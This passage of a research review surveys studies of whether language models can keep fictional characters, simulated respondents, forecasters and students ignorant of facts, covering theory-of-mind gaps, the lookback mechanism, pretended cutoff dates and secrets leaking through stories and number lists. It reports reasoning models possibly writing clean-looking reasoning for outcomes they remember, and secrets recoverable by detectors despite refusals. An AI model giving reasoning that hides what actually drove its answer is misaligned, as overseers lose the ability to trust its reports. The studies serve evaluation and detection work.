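A reminder also tells the model which fact matters. In a murder mystery, for example, nobody would normally ask whether the cook knows about the poison before each of her lines. The instruction to think about awareness is more practical because it doesn't name the fact and a designer could use it in every scene. A vaguer system prompt that asked models to consider everyone's mental state changed behavior scores by only −2 to +6 points.

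Giving GPT-4o a persona, such as a lawyer, a factory worker or a clinical psychologist, made little difference to its judgment score, which stayed between 15.5% and 17.2%. These personas were readers of the story rather than characters in it.

### Does the gap persist?

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the reasoning for the harder questions or have the knowledge and don't apply it. They define the gap as

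gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that apply them.

On SimpleToM, three small open-weight models showed gaps of 21 to 72 points between their accuracy on characters' mental states and their accuracy on characters' behavior. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behavior questions. With a reminder, its behavior score rose to 63.2%, so much of the failure was in applying what it could already infer about mental states. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, which suggests the exact figures depend on how researchers pose and score the questions.

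An improvement on one kind of question may not carry over to another. When Saxena and colleagues put a related question and its answer in the prompt, Llama's behavior score rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its judgment score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap between kinds of question can also be small. On another test, OpenToM, scores on questions about attitudes and questions about beliefs never differed by more than 8.5 points.

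Chung and colleagues report that two larger 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4-Flash, got 49.7% and 67.0% of their selection of SimpleToM questions right. The gap between performance on mental states and performance on behavior and judgment may persist in current models, but these overall scores don't show its size. The scores are also uncertain, because Chung and colleagues report 55.2% for GPT-3.5, while Gu and colleagues measured an average of 24.4% for the same version.

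*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found a similar inconsistency using a different test. GPT-4o had to predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions. Its predictions did not fit with its inferences, whereas the two would fit if both came from one consistent understanding of how people behave.

### Why a high score does not establish a partition

A theory-of-mind question usually names a character and a fact, and the model only has to decide whether that character knows it. In the murder mystery, the player may ask the cook how dinner went. The model then has to recognize without prompting that the poison is relevant, work out that the cook doesn't know about it, and keep her whole answer consistent with her not knowing. Most theory-of-mind tests measure only whether the model can work out what a character knows.

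A model can therefore get a perfect score and still leak, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in Zhang's study.

Small error rates also add up over a long game, and one leak may be enough to spoil a mystery. If a character leaked in 2% of its lines, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak in 50 lines would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The scores are still useful, and FANToM scores predicted secret-keeping well in He and colleagues' games. A model that reads the full scene but can't tell who was in the room is unlikely to keep the cook ignorant. If the model reads a character view instead, whoever prepares the view has to work out who was in the room.

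### How a model looks up a belief

Test scores don't show how a model arrives at its answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examined the computation inside Llama-3-70B as it answered questions about simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

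The model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which it revises in each of its 80 layers. In each layer, *attention* can bring information from earlier words to later ones. Prakash and colleagues found that the model repeatedly uses attention in a pattern they call a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the *address*, sits beside information that may be useful later, and the other, the *pointer*, goes to the place where the model will need that information. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored there.

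When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model proceeds as follows:

1. *Ordering labels.* The model labels Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee get the corresponding labels for second place.
2. *Binding.* The model copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which also carries its own label. The three labels together record that Bob, the bottle and the first drink belong together.
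3. *Binding lookback.* The question names Bob and the bottle, so the model brings their labels to the last position before the answer. It matches them with the record at "beer" and retrieves the label "first drink", but not yet the word itself.
4. *Answer lookback.* The model uses the label "first drink" to find the word "beer", and gives that as its answer.

The right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown", because no record connects Bob with the cup. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses a *visibility lookback*. It creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and when it processes the question, it uses a copy of that label to look back and retrieve information about Carla. This information is probably Carla's ordering label, although a story with only two characters isn't enough to confirm that. The model can then answer that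 Bob believes the cup contains coffee.

### What swapping the numbers showed

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on pairs of stories. They copied the numbers for certain words from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Each test used 80 cases with the same structure, all of which the model had answered correctly without the copying.

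In one test, the right answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks, so its right answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the numbers at the last position from the other story into the original at a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word by that layer.

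Copying the same position from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is the right answer to neither question. The account predicts this because the copying transferred the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had carried the word "tea" forward instead, "beer" would be hard to explain.

The other swaps located the remaining steps:

| Where the researchers swapped the numbers | Layers with the predicted effect | Change in the answer |
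|---|---|---|
| Names of the characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| The two drinks, using a story with its sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Last position | 34–52 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Last position | after 56 | "coffee" to "tea" |
| Sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 | "unknown" to a drink |
| Question and answer | after 31 | "unknown" to a drink |
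| Sentence about who can see whom, plus question and answer | after 10 | "unknown" to a drink |

The last three rows are the evidence for the visibility lookback. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping only the visibility sentence or only the question and answer had no effect, but swapping both did. We would expect this if the two places held matching copies of a label, since replacing only one would break the match. Prakash and colleagues also found evidence of the lookback mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

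### A shared store of facts

These experiments show that a model can systematically track characters' separate beliefs, but not that it keeps a separate version of the story for each character. Beer and coffee each appear once in a shared context, and the model looks up Bob's belief when a question names him. When the model correctly answers "unknown" for Carla and the bottle, the word "beer" and its record are still present, and nothing in the mechanism prevents the model from using them in another sentence.

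Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues found the lookback mechanism, was right about mental states in 97.8% of SimpleToM's stories. But it correctly predicted only 58.2% of the actions and correctly judged only 10.0% of them. Nobody swapped its internal numbers on those stories, so it isn't known whether the lookback fails there or whether the model finds the character's belief and then doesn't use it.

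Prakash and colleagues studied how models answer direct questions, not how they write a character's lines. Their method could be extended to role-play with Zhang's scene about Mira and the glove, which has a field stating whether Mira heard the remark. An experimenter could swap the model's internal activations at that field between the "true" and "false" versions, first while the model answers a question about whether she heard it and then while it writes her reply to her companion. If the swap changed the answer but not the reply, the model would be tracking what Mira heard without using it to write her lines. Qwen3.5-9B's answers in that scene already fit this pattern.

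## Can a character be ignorant of what the model learned in training?

A character view can hide the case notes from the cook, but it can't hide the fact that foxglove is dangerous, because that fact is in the model's weights. If the model were trained to forget it, the butler would lose it too, and he needs it to commit the crime. The remaining option is an instruction such as "you have never heard of foxglove", which requires the model to imitate ignorance of something it learned in training.

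Leaks from the weights are also harder to measure. Zhang could replace the glove with the broom and see whether Mira's answer changed. Researchers can't swap a fact in the weights as easily, so they need another way to estimate how a character would answer if the model didn't know that fact.

### Real products and invented twins

Lee and colleagues used invented names for this purpose. They collected obscure real names from six areas, including supplements, household chemicals and brands, and noted whether each item's documented record was favorable or unfavorable. For each item, they made up a *twin*, a similar-looking name that refers to nothing, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. They discarded 697 of 1,158 candidate twins because at least one model in the study claimed to recognize them. This left 88 favorable and 90 unfavorable items, each with one twin.

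Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families then rated each name from 1 to 7, after being told to answer as survey respondents who had never heard of it. If this instruction worked fully, a real item and its twin should get about the same rating.

Favorable items scored 0.32 points above their twins, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.41. All five models showed the difference, from 0.19 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the respondents' denials had not revealed it. The instruction still kept most of the models' knowledge out of the ratings, since the same models rated favorable items at least 2.8 points above unfavorable ones when they played experts who could use that knowledge.

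### Opposite effects that cancel out

The unfavorable items scored 0.08 points above their twins on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could suggest that models leak only good reputations, but the household chemicals contradict that. Here the question was how safe the item was for use around the home. Favorable chemicals scored 0.285 points above their twins, and unfavorable ones scored 0.565 points below. Lee and colleagues split these two differences into two components:

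F = (0.285 − 0.565)/2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565)/2 = +0.425

F is the part that moves both kinds of item in the same direction, such as a bonus for sounding like a real product. S is the part that follows the item's record. This reading assumes that good and bad records have equally strong effects. S is much larger than F here, so respondents who had "never heard of" the chemicals still tended to rate the hazardous ones as less safe.

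Brands showed the reverse. When asked how likely they were to buy from a company, respondents rated real companies with good records 0.505 points above invented ones, and real companies with bad records 0.631 points above. F is therefore +0.568 and S is only −0.063. Real companies may have scored higher even with bad records because the model recognized them as real.

Unfavorable items scored 0.36 points below their twins across household chemicals and food additives, but 0.44 points above them across brands and civic organizations. Pooling all six areas cancels most of this out, so anyone who checked a simulated survey only by its overall average would miss both effects. Lee and colleagues chose the grouping after seeing the results, and the areas differ in their items as well as their questions, so the questions' wording may not be the cause.

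The twins are imperfect stand-ins because names alone evidently carry hints. With no character to play, models rated the twins of favorable items 0.79 points above the twins of unfavorable ones, although none of the twins exist. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to its twin, because "husk" is an ordinary word for the shell of a grain and "humb" is not a word. Lee and colleagues did not survey any people, so nobody knows how much of the 0.32 points a truly ignorant respondent would produce.

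### Forecasting from a pretended date

Forecasting offers a different comparison, because a model can't have learned the outcome of events after its training data ends. Researchers who test models as forecasters would like to use old questions, which they can score at once, and tell the model to pretend it is an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Going by the models' stated cutoff dates, all nine could have learned the answers to 201 questions, and none could have learned the answers to the other 276.

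Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

If pretending worked, the models would score about the same on questions whose answers they could have learned in training and questions whose answers they could not. Without the instruction to pretend, they did much better on the first set. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly.

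The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leak. When they reasoned step by step, an automated check found no reference to later events in about 98% of their reasoning. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 at 100% and cited parliamentary votes it should not have known about. Usually the reasoning seemed to rely only on past cases, but the scores on old questions were still too good for models that didn't know the outcomes.

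The three models trained to reason had slightly cleaner reasoning than the other six but a larger remaining gap (0.097 versus 0.067). Li and colleagues suggest that training for both correct answers and compliant reasoning teaches models to build an acceptable argument for an outcome they remember. These models may instead remember more outcomes, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

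### Could skill or difficulty explain the gap?

The later questions might just be harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers most or all of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September 2024, scored 0.204.

Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain this difference. DeepSeek could be more skilled in general, but it led only on questions whose answers it could have learned. On questions later than either model's data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. That makes a general difference in skill unlikely, although a comparison of only two models can't rule out that DeepSeek happened to be better on the topics of late 2024.

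The comparison also doesn't show what leaked. DeepSeek may have recalled the outcomes, or it may have predicted them from news from the autumn of 2024. Either would violate an instruction to use nothing later than 2022, but only the first would mean that the model had learned the answers in training.

Two other results support the idea that information leaked. Each model's scores worsened sharply at its own cutoff date, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with early predictions that scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a much smaller difference than the models'. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sets may still differ somewhat in difficulty.

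The stated cutoff dates are uncertain. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call them a guideline, not a guarantee. They told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The model may have been guessing, since the press had discussed the visit in October.

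One of Li and colleagues' examples has this problem. They classify a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 2025 as one whose answer the model could not know. The ceasefire began in November 2024, the model's data reached January 2025, and its reasoning cited a report from two days before the deal. Errors like this improve scores in the supposedly ignorant condition, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

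Paleka and colleagues also describe a leak that forgetting could not prevent. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. The model can infer that the answer is no from the fact that the tester already has it.

### Better ways to ask for ignorance

Models follow an instruction to forget better when the question asks directly about what they should forget. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models from 2024 to pretend their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They succeeded 82.5% of the time on facts that had changed, such as who was president, and 70.0% on words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", which once meant the sound of a clock. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model pretending its knowledge ends in 2018 should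 expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that moved them to 2021.

Models trained to reason did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3. This seems to conflict with the larger forecasting gaps that Li and colleagues found in reasoning models, but the tasks differ. The Olympics question has two possible answers, and a model can work out that it should answer 2020 even though it learned about 2021 in training. A forecast has no single fact to set aside, and a remembered outcome can raise a probability from 60% to 80% without any visible sign.

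In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write a short statement before answering. In *self-recall*, the model restates the cutoff it has to respect. In *question-recall*, it notes relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the same three kinds of question.

| Model and instruction | Changed facts | Word meanings | Indirect effects |
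|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o* | | | |
| Cutoff date only | 64.7 | 66.8 | 50.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.0 | 65.4 | 25.1 |
| Self-recall, then question-recall | 74.3 | 71.1 | 66.4 |
| *Llama 3.3 70B* | | | |
| Cutoff date only | 68.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70.8 | 71.8 | 32.6 |
| Self-recall, then question-recall | 80.3 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| *GPT-OSS-120B* | | | |
| Cutoff date only | 80.7 | 66.6 | 61.6 |
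| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.6 | 63.4 | 61.2 |
| Self-recall, then question-recall | 78.8 | 68.3 | 70.2 |

These rates are not comparable with those from 2025, because Asai and colleagues kept only the factual and indirect questions that every model could answer without a cutoff. The two recall steps helped most with the indirect questions, where asking GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its success. Asai and colleagues suspect that a model reasoning freely recalls the later events and then uses them.

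They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, while telling it to pretend that its knowledge ended zero to nine years before the event. The recall steps raised its success from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure whether the model can still use what it knows from before the cutoff.

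### Characters who know too much about the future

A character partway through a novel shouldn't know the rest of the plot. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models on playing characters from four popular series at particular moments in their stories. In its opening example, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which happens much later. GPT-4o handled only 46% of questions about the future correctly, although it was instructed not to mention later events.

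In one of the methods that Ahn and colleagues proposed, the model first worked out when the event in the question takes place. If the event was still in the character's future, the program added a warning not to answer. This raised GPT-4o's success on questions about future events to 94.5%, but lowered its success on questions about events the character had witnessed, which it was permitted to answer, from 90% to 83%.

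In 2026, Han and colleagues tested historical characters with newer models. In their main example, a model playing William Shakespeare says no when asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the series *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate call, the model, again as Shakespeare, is asked who taught her to play chess. It picks "Mr. Shaibel, the custodian" from a list that also includes "I cannot answer that question."

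GPT-5.5's characters denied knowing the person in 643 such cases, but then never declined to answer a question about them. They chose the true answer 519 times. In 510 of those cases, GPT-5.5 also answered correctly when it played the person, so these were probably not lucky guesses. GPT-4o's characters failed to decline in 571 cases but chose the true answer in only 60. Random picks among the four options other than declining would have given about 143. GPT-4o's characters were mostly bluffing, so a failure to decline does not always mean that knowledge leaked.

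GPT-5.5 made this mistake 4.5% of the time with modern inventions and 87.8% of the time with people from outside the character's world. The form of the questions may explain part of the difference. Shakespeare might be asked what he does when his smartphone battery dies, which is about his own life, while the question about Beth Harmon reads like a quiz.

GPT-4o declined 80.6% of questions, up from 10.4%, when it was first asked in the same conversation whether the character knew the person. Han and colleagues caution that the model may have declined only to stay consistent with its earlier "no". This might not matter to a game designer, because players would still see a consistent character.

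### Simulated students who can't make the right mistakes

Trainee teachers can practice on simulated pupils, who need to be wrong in a particular way. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a simulated third-grader, Raphael, who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, so he believes that 325 − 74 is 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, he should have said 315 but gave the correct answer, 295.

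In another exchange, Raphael correctly explained to the teacher what was wrong with his method, although he was supposed to believe in it. His profile describes the error, so the model could have taken the diagnosis from its context instead of its weights.

Xu and colleagues studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. The most common violation of a pupil's profile was showing too much knowledge, which made up 67% of violations in the subtraction task. Xu and colleagues selected conversations with at least one violation, so the study can't show how often simulated pupils violate their profiles overall.

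They then repeated the moments at which pupils played by GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge or awareness of their errors. In the subtraction task, the model violated the pupil's profile again in 61.7% of attempts when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 88.3% when it also saw the original conversation. The rate was 70.0% when the model wrote all the pupil's earlier replies afresh. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of a long conversation, because the original one may already have contained slips.

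Stronger models generally slipped less, but high reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly worse in conversations. Small differences are uncertain, because human reviewers agreed with the automated judges on only 81% of the replies they checked.

A model can do much better when it is given one precisely described mistake and has to answer only one question. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave models 60 short questions about programs, each with a description of a beginner's misconception. One imaginary beginner thinks Python always evaluates both sides of an "and", so expects an error where there is none. Claude Opus 5 chose the beginner's answer 96.7% of the time.

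When imitating a beginner, Qwen3-coder, which has extra training on code, gave the correct answer 53.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the general Qwen3 model of the same size. Qwen3-coder's reasoning started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem. Heavy training on correct answers may prevent a model from imitating a beginner. Knowing the subject well doesn't, since Opus 5 could imitate one even though it answered every question correctly as itself.

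These questions were also multiple choice, and none required the model to maintain a misconception when a teacher challenged it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) treats this as a stricter requirement than giving a typical wrong answer.

A prompt that asks only for a weak student gives the model much less guidance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested more than 20 models on real exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics. Even when told to act as weak students, the models kept much of their ability to solve questions that people find hard. They also estimated difficulty poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 between their estimates and the difficulty for real students, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

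That weakness matters for a remedy proposed in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), in which a second model supervises the first and estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact or method. If the estimate is 30%, the supervisor allows the knowledgeable answer three times in ten, so that a simulated class contains a realistic mixture of pupils. The mixture can be only as realistic as the supervisor's estimates.

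## Does a secret shape a text that never states it?

In Lee and colleagues' survey, simulated respondents who denied knowing a real product still rated it slightly above its invented counterpart. Writing a story involves far more choices than giving a rating, so a secret can affect it in more ways. In Holtzman and West's experiment, a second model, the reader, had to pick which of two stories went with a secret word that neither story mentioned.

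The writer was told not to mention the secret word or hint at it, but could choose the subject. The 15 secrets included objects such as "lighthouse", abstract ideas such as "patience" and neutral words such as "invoice". A reader guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

Some stories made the choice easy. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes "the great lens". When it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who tightens the instrument's strings and draws a bow across them. In a separate test that allowed up to 20 guesses, the reader named both secret words on the first guess.

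The table shows the results when each model read its own stories. The middle columns give the percentage of correct choices between two stories under two instructions to the writer. The last column gives the naming test results under the milder instruction.

| Writer and reader | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid every association | Word named, out of 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
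| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

Each score comes from about 420 comparisons among only 15 stories. The reader compares each story with each of the other 14 four times, so a single revealing story affects 56 comparisons. Holtzman and West's significance tests treat the comparisons as independent, so they overstate the certainty. The high scores are still credible, because the top four models also scored 60% to 78% with 15 randomly drawn nouns and with 15 words that each model chose for itself.

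### Writing away from the word

The stricter instruction told the model to write about something unrelated and to avoid any theme, image or word that could be associated with the secret. Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at more than 90 miles an hour. Under this instruction, readers usually picked the wrong story. For Opus they were right 25% of the time, so someone who reversed every answer would be right 75% of the time, almost as often as readers were under the milder instruction. Reversing the answers for GPT-5.4 gives 91%, higher than the result for any model under the milder instruction.

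Avoidance can produce this result even if nothing in the story looks strange. Suppose one in five ordinary stories includes a scene of patient waiting, and a story that hides "patience" never does. A reader looking for patience will wrongly choose the ordinary story whenever it has such a scene and guess the rest of the time, so the reader is right in 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases. The models that scored far below 50% were following their instruction. To leave no trace, a writer would have to include patience as often as it would without a secret, which the instruction forbids.

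Sonnet's stories can reveal a secret by what they leave out. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, for secrets as unrelated as "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead.

A reader can use such clues only if they know the writer was avoiding the word. When Holtzman and West told readers to look for conspicuous absences, accuracy rose to 60% for Opus and 70% for Grok 4 but stayed below 50% for the other four models they tested this way. The stricter instruction also reduced how often readers named the secret, from 45 trials to 2 out of 210 across all seven models. A player in a murder mystery has an easier task than a reader trying to name a word, because the list of suspects is short.

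### Does every model leak?

Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, including the two that scored below 50% under the milder instruction. The reasoning is sound. If the stories did not depend on the secrets, any two stories would be just as likely to have each other's secrets, and swapping the secrets would turn every right answer into a wrong one. The expected score would then be exactly 50%, however poor the reader. A true rate below 50% therefore proves that the secret affected the text, but not that a reader could exploit this, since the reader would have to know when to reverse the answer.

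GPT-5.4's true rate may not be below 50% just because it scored 42%, though. Its scores varied widely between words: 100% for "entropy" and 86% for "justice", but 4% for "copper" and 0% for "bracket". If the scores for single words typically differ from their average by 30 points, an average over 15 words has a standard error of about 8 points, so a model with a true rate of 50% could easily score 42% by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation given that GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% on the other two word lists, with 41% and 33%.

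Other models did poorly on GPT-5.4's stories. Opus picked the right answer 43% of the time and DeepSeek exactly 50%. But Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, so the clues in those stories don't depend on a model recognizing its own habits. Holtzman and West did not formally test human readers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also came close to keeping the secret. Its readers correctly told a story written with a secret from one written without a secret 48.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

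Under the stricter instruction, both models' stories clearly depended on the secret. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, scoring 78% under the milder instruction and close to chance under the stricter one. Every model therefore leaked under at least one instruction, but three of the seven came close to neutral under the other.

### Jokes, essays and model size

The kind of text made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five models under the milder instruction. In the first four columns of numbers, the secret was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. In the last column, it was in the user's message.

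| Model | Stories | Long jokes | Essays | Short jokes | Stories, secret in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 70.0 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 93.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 55.5 |

The essays were nearly as long as the stories, so length alone doesn't explain the differences. Holtzman and West suggest that the fixed form of a five-paragraph essay leaves less room for the secret. Llama's essays leaked the secret through their topics, such as live music when the secret was "violin".

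The models kept telling the same short jokes, so the jokes did not leak the secrets. Opus told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four. The jokes may still have revealed that there was a secret, because Opus told the library joke all 15 times when it had none. Someone who knew this could take the atoms joke as a sign of a secret. But the prompts with and without a secret also differed in other wording, which may have caused the change.

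Larger models appeared to leak more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while the 70-billion model scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. But each model read its own stories by default, and the two outside readers judged only the five models in the table. The small models may therefore have written equally revealing stories but missed the clues when reading them. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) started from a different explanation, that small models may not have learned the associations that cause such leaks.

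### Associations that reach the wrong character

The story experiments build on *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024), which named the phenomenon *semantic leakage*. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes, and its story about a child called Coral was full of seashells, crabs and dolphins.

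Gonen and colleagues gave 13 models 109 prompts, each with and without the irrelevant word. They scored each pair of replies 1 if the reply to the prompt with the word was closer in meaning to that word, 0 if the other reply was closer, and 0.5 if there was no difference. A model without semantic leakage would average 50%. The averages ranged from 61% to 86% across models and measures of similarity. Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the versions without that training, perhaps because the training rewards more specific answers.

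Nobody had asked these models to ignore the word, and a person who mentions a blue pan might enjoy a blue recipe. The models may also have been producing a coherent description of someone who likes yellow. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested the second explanation in *Guilt by Association* by linking the word to one person and having the model complete a sentence about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than with prompts about one person. Eight of the nine were small open-weight models, and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

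Chen and colleagues found the same effect with gender stereotypes. When someone in the prompt walked past a flower shop, or came near something else associated with women, the models called that person female 35% of the time, compared with 14% for a neutral prompt. Across male and female stereotypes, being near the stereotyped thing had 73% as much effect as engaging with it, for example by shopping at the flower shop.

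The same effect could occur when one model plays several characters. Telling the model that the cook doesn't know the butler loves opera might stop her from mentioning it, but she could still name an aria as her favorite song. That answer wouldn't look like a leak unless someone compared it with her answers in a game where the butler loved football.

### Secrets that are numbers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether a secret number affects a model's replies to ordinary requests. They told eight proprietary models to keep a random number secret, then trained a separate program for each model to infer the number from its replies. The models always refused to state the number when asked directly. With the most revealing requests, the programs recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and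 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus.

Requests for lists of numbers revealed the most about a secret number, while open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. This is the opposite of the result for secret words, probably because a story rarely needs a four-digit number, so a writer has few chances to avoid one.

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to avoidance, which they measure as

suppression = 1 − P(secret)/P(uniform).

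P(secret) is the guarded number's share of all the numbers of that length that the model writes, and P(uniform) is the share it would have if all such numbers were equally likely. A model that never writes the guarded number scores 1, and one that writes it as often as chance predicts scores 0. When the context contained several numbers, the programs could recover only the guarded one. Since the other numbers were in the context too, the order to guard a number must have caused the leak.

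Firmer instructions could make the leak worse. A program inferred 5% of the digits correctly from Opus's replies when the model had a one-line instruction and 64% when it had a long, emphatic policy, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did little to avoid the number, and the programs never did better than chance on their replies when the secret had four digits or more.

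Fairoze and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 routine writing tasks with a random selection of a user's personal details in its context. A trained program detected a given detail in 64% of the cases where it was present and gave false alarms in 32% of the cases where it was absent. A judge that looked only for explicit mentions detected the detail in 8% of cases where it was present, with 2% false alarms.

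The newest models in the story and number experiments date from early 2026. Two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, almost never named forbidden facts in Zhang's scenes. But Zhang counted only named facts, so those results don't show whether a secret still influences these models' choice of setting or imagery.

### Does avoiding a word require thinking of it?

Holtzman and West propose that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that this attention lets the word influence the text. If the word is "violin" and a story could equally well be set in an office or an orchestra, a slight influence may lead the model to choose the orchestra.

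Their own results show that this can't be the whole explanation. When they gave models a word without asking for secrecy, readers matched the stories of four models to the word 97% to 100% of the time. Telling the models not to reveal the word lowered this rate by 20 to 27 points for three of them and by 57 for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without that instruction. Evidently, having a word in the context is enough to move a story toward it, as in semantic leakage. The need to avoid the word could better explain why some stories move away from it.

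Several researchers have looked for the forbidden word inside the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes internal patterns in Claude that correspond to particular words. Telling Claude not to think about something produced a weaker pattern for it than telling Claude to think about it, but a much stronger one than never mentioning it.

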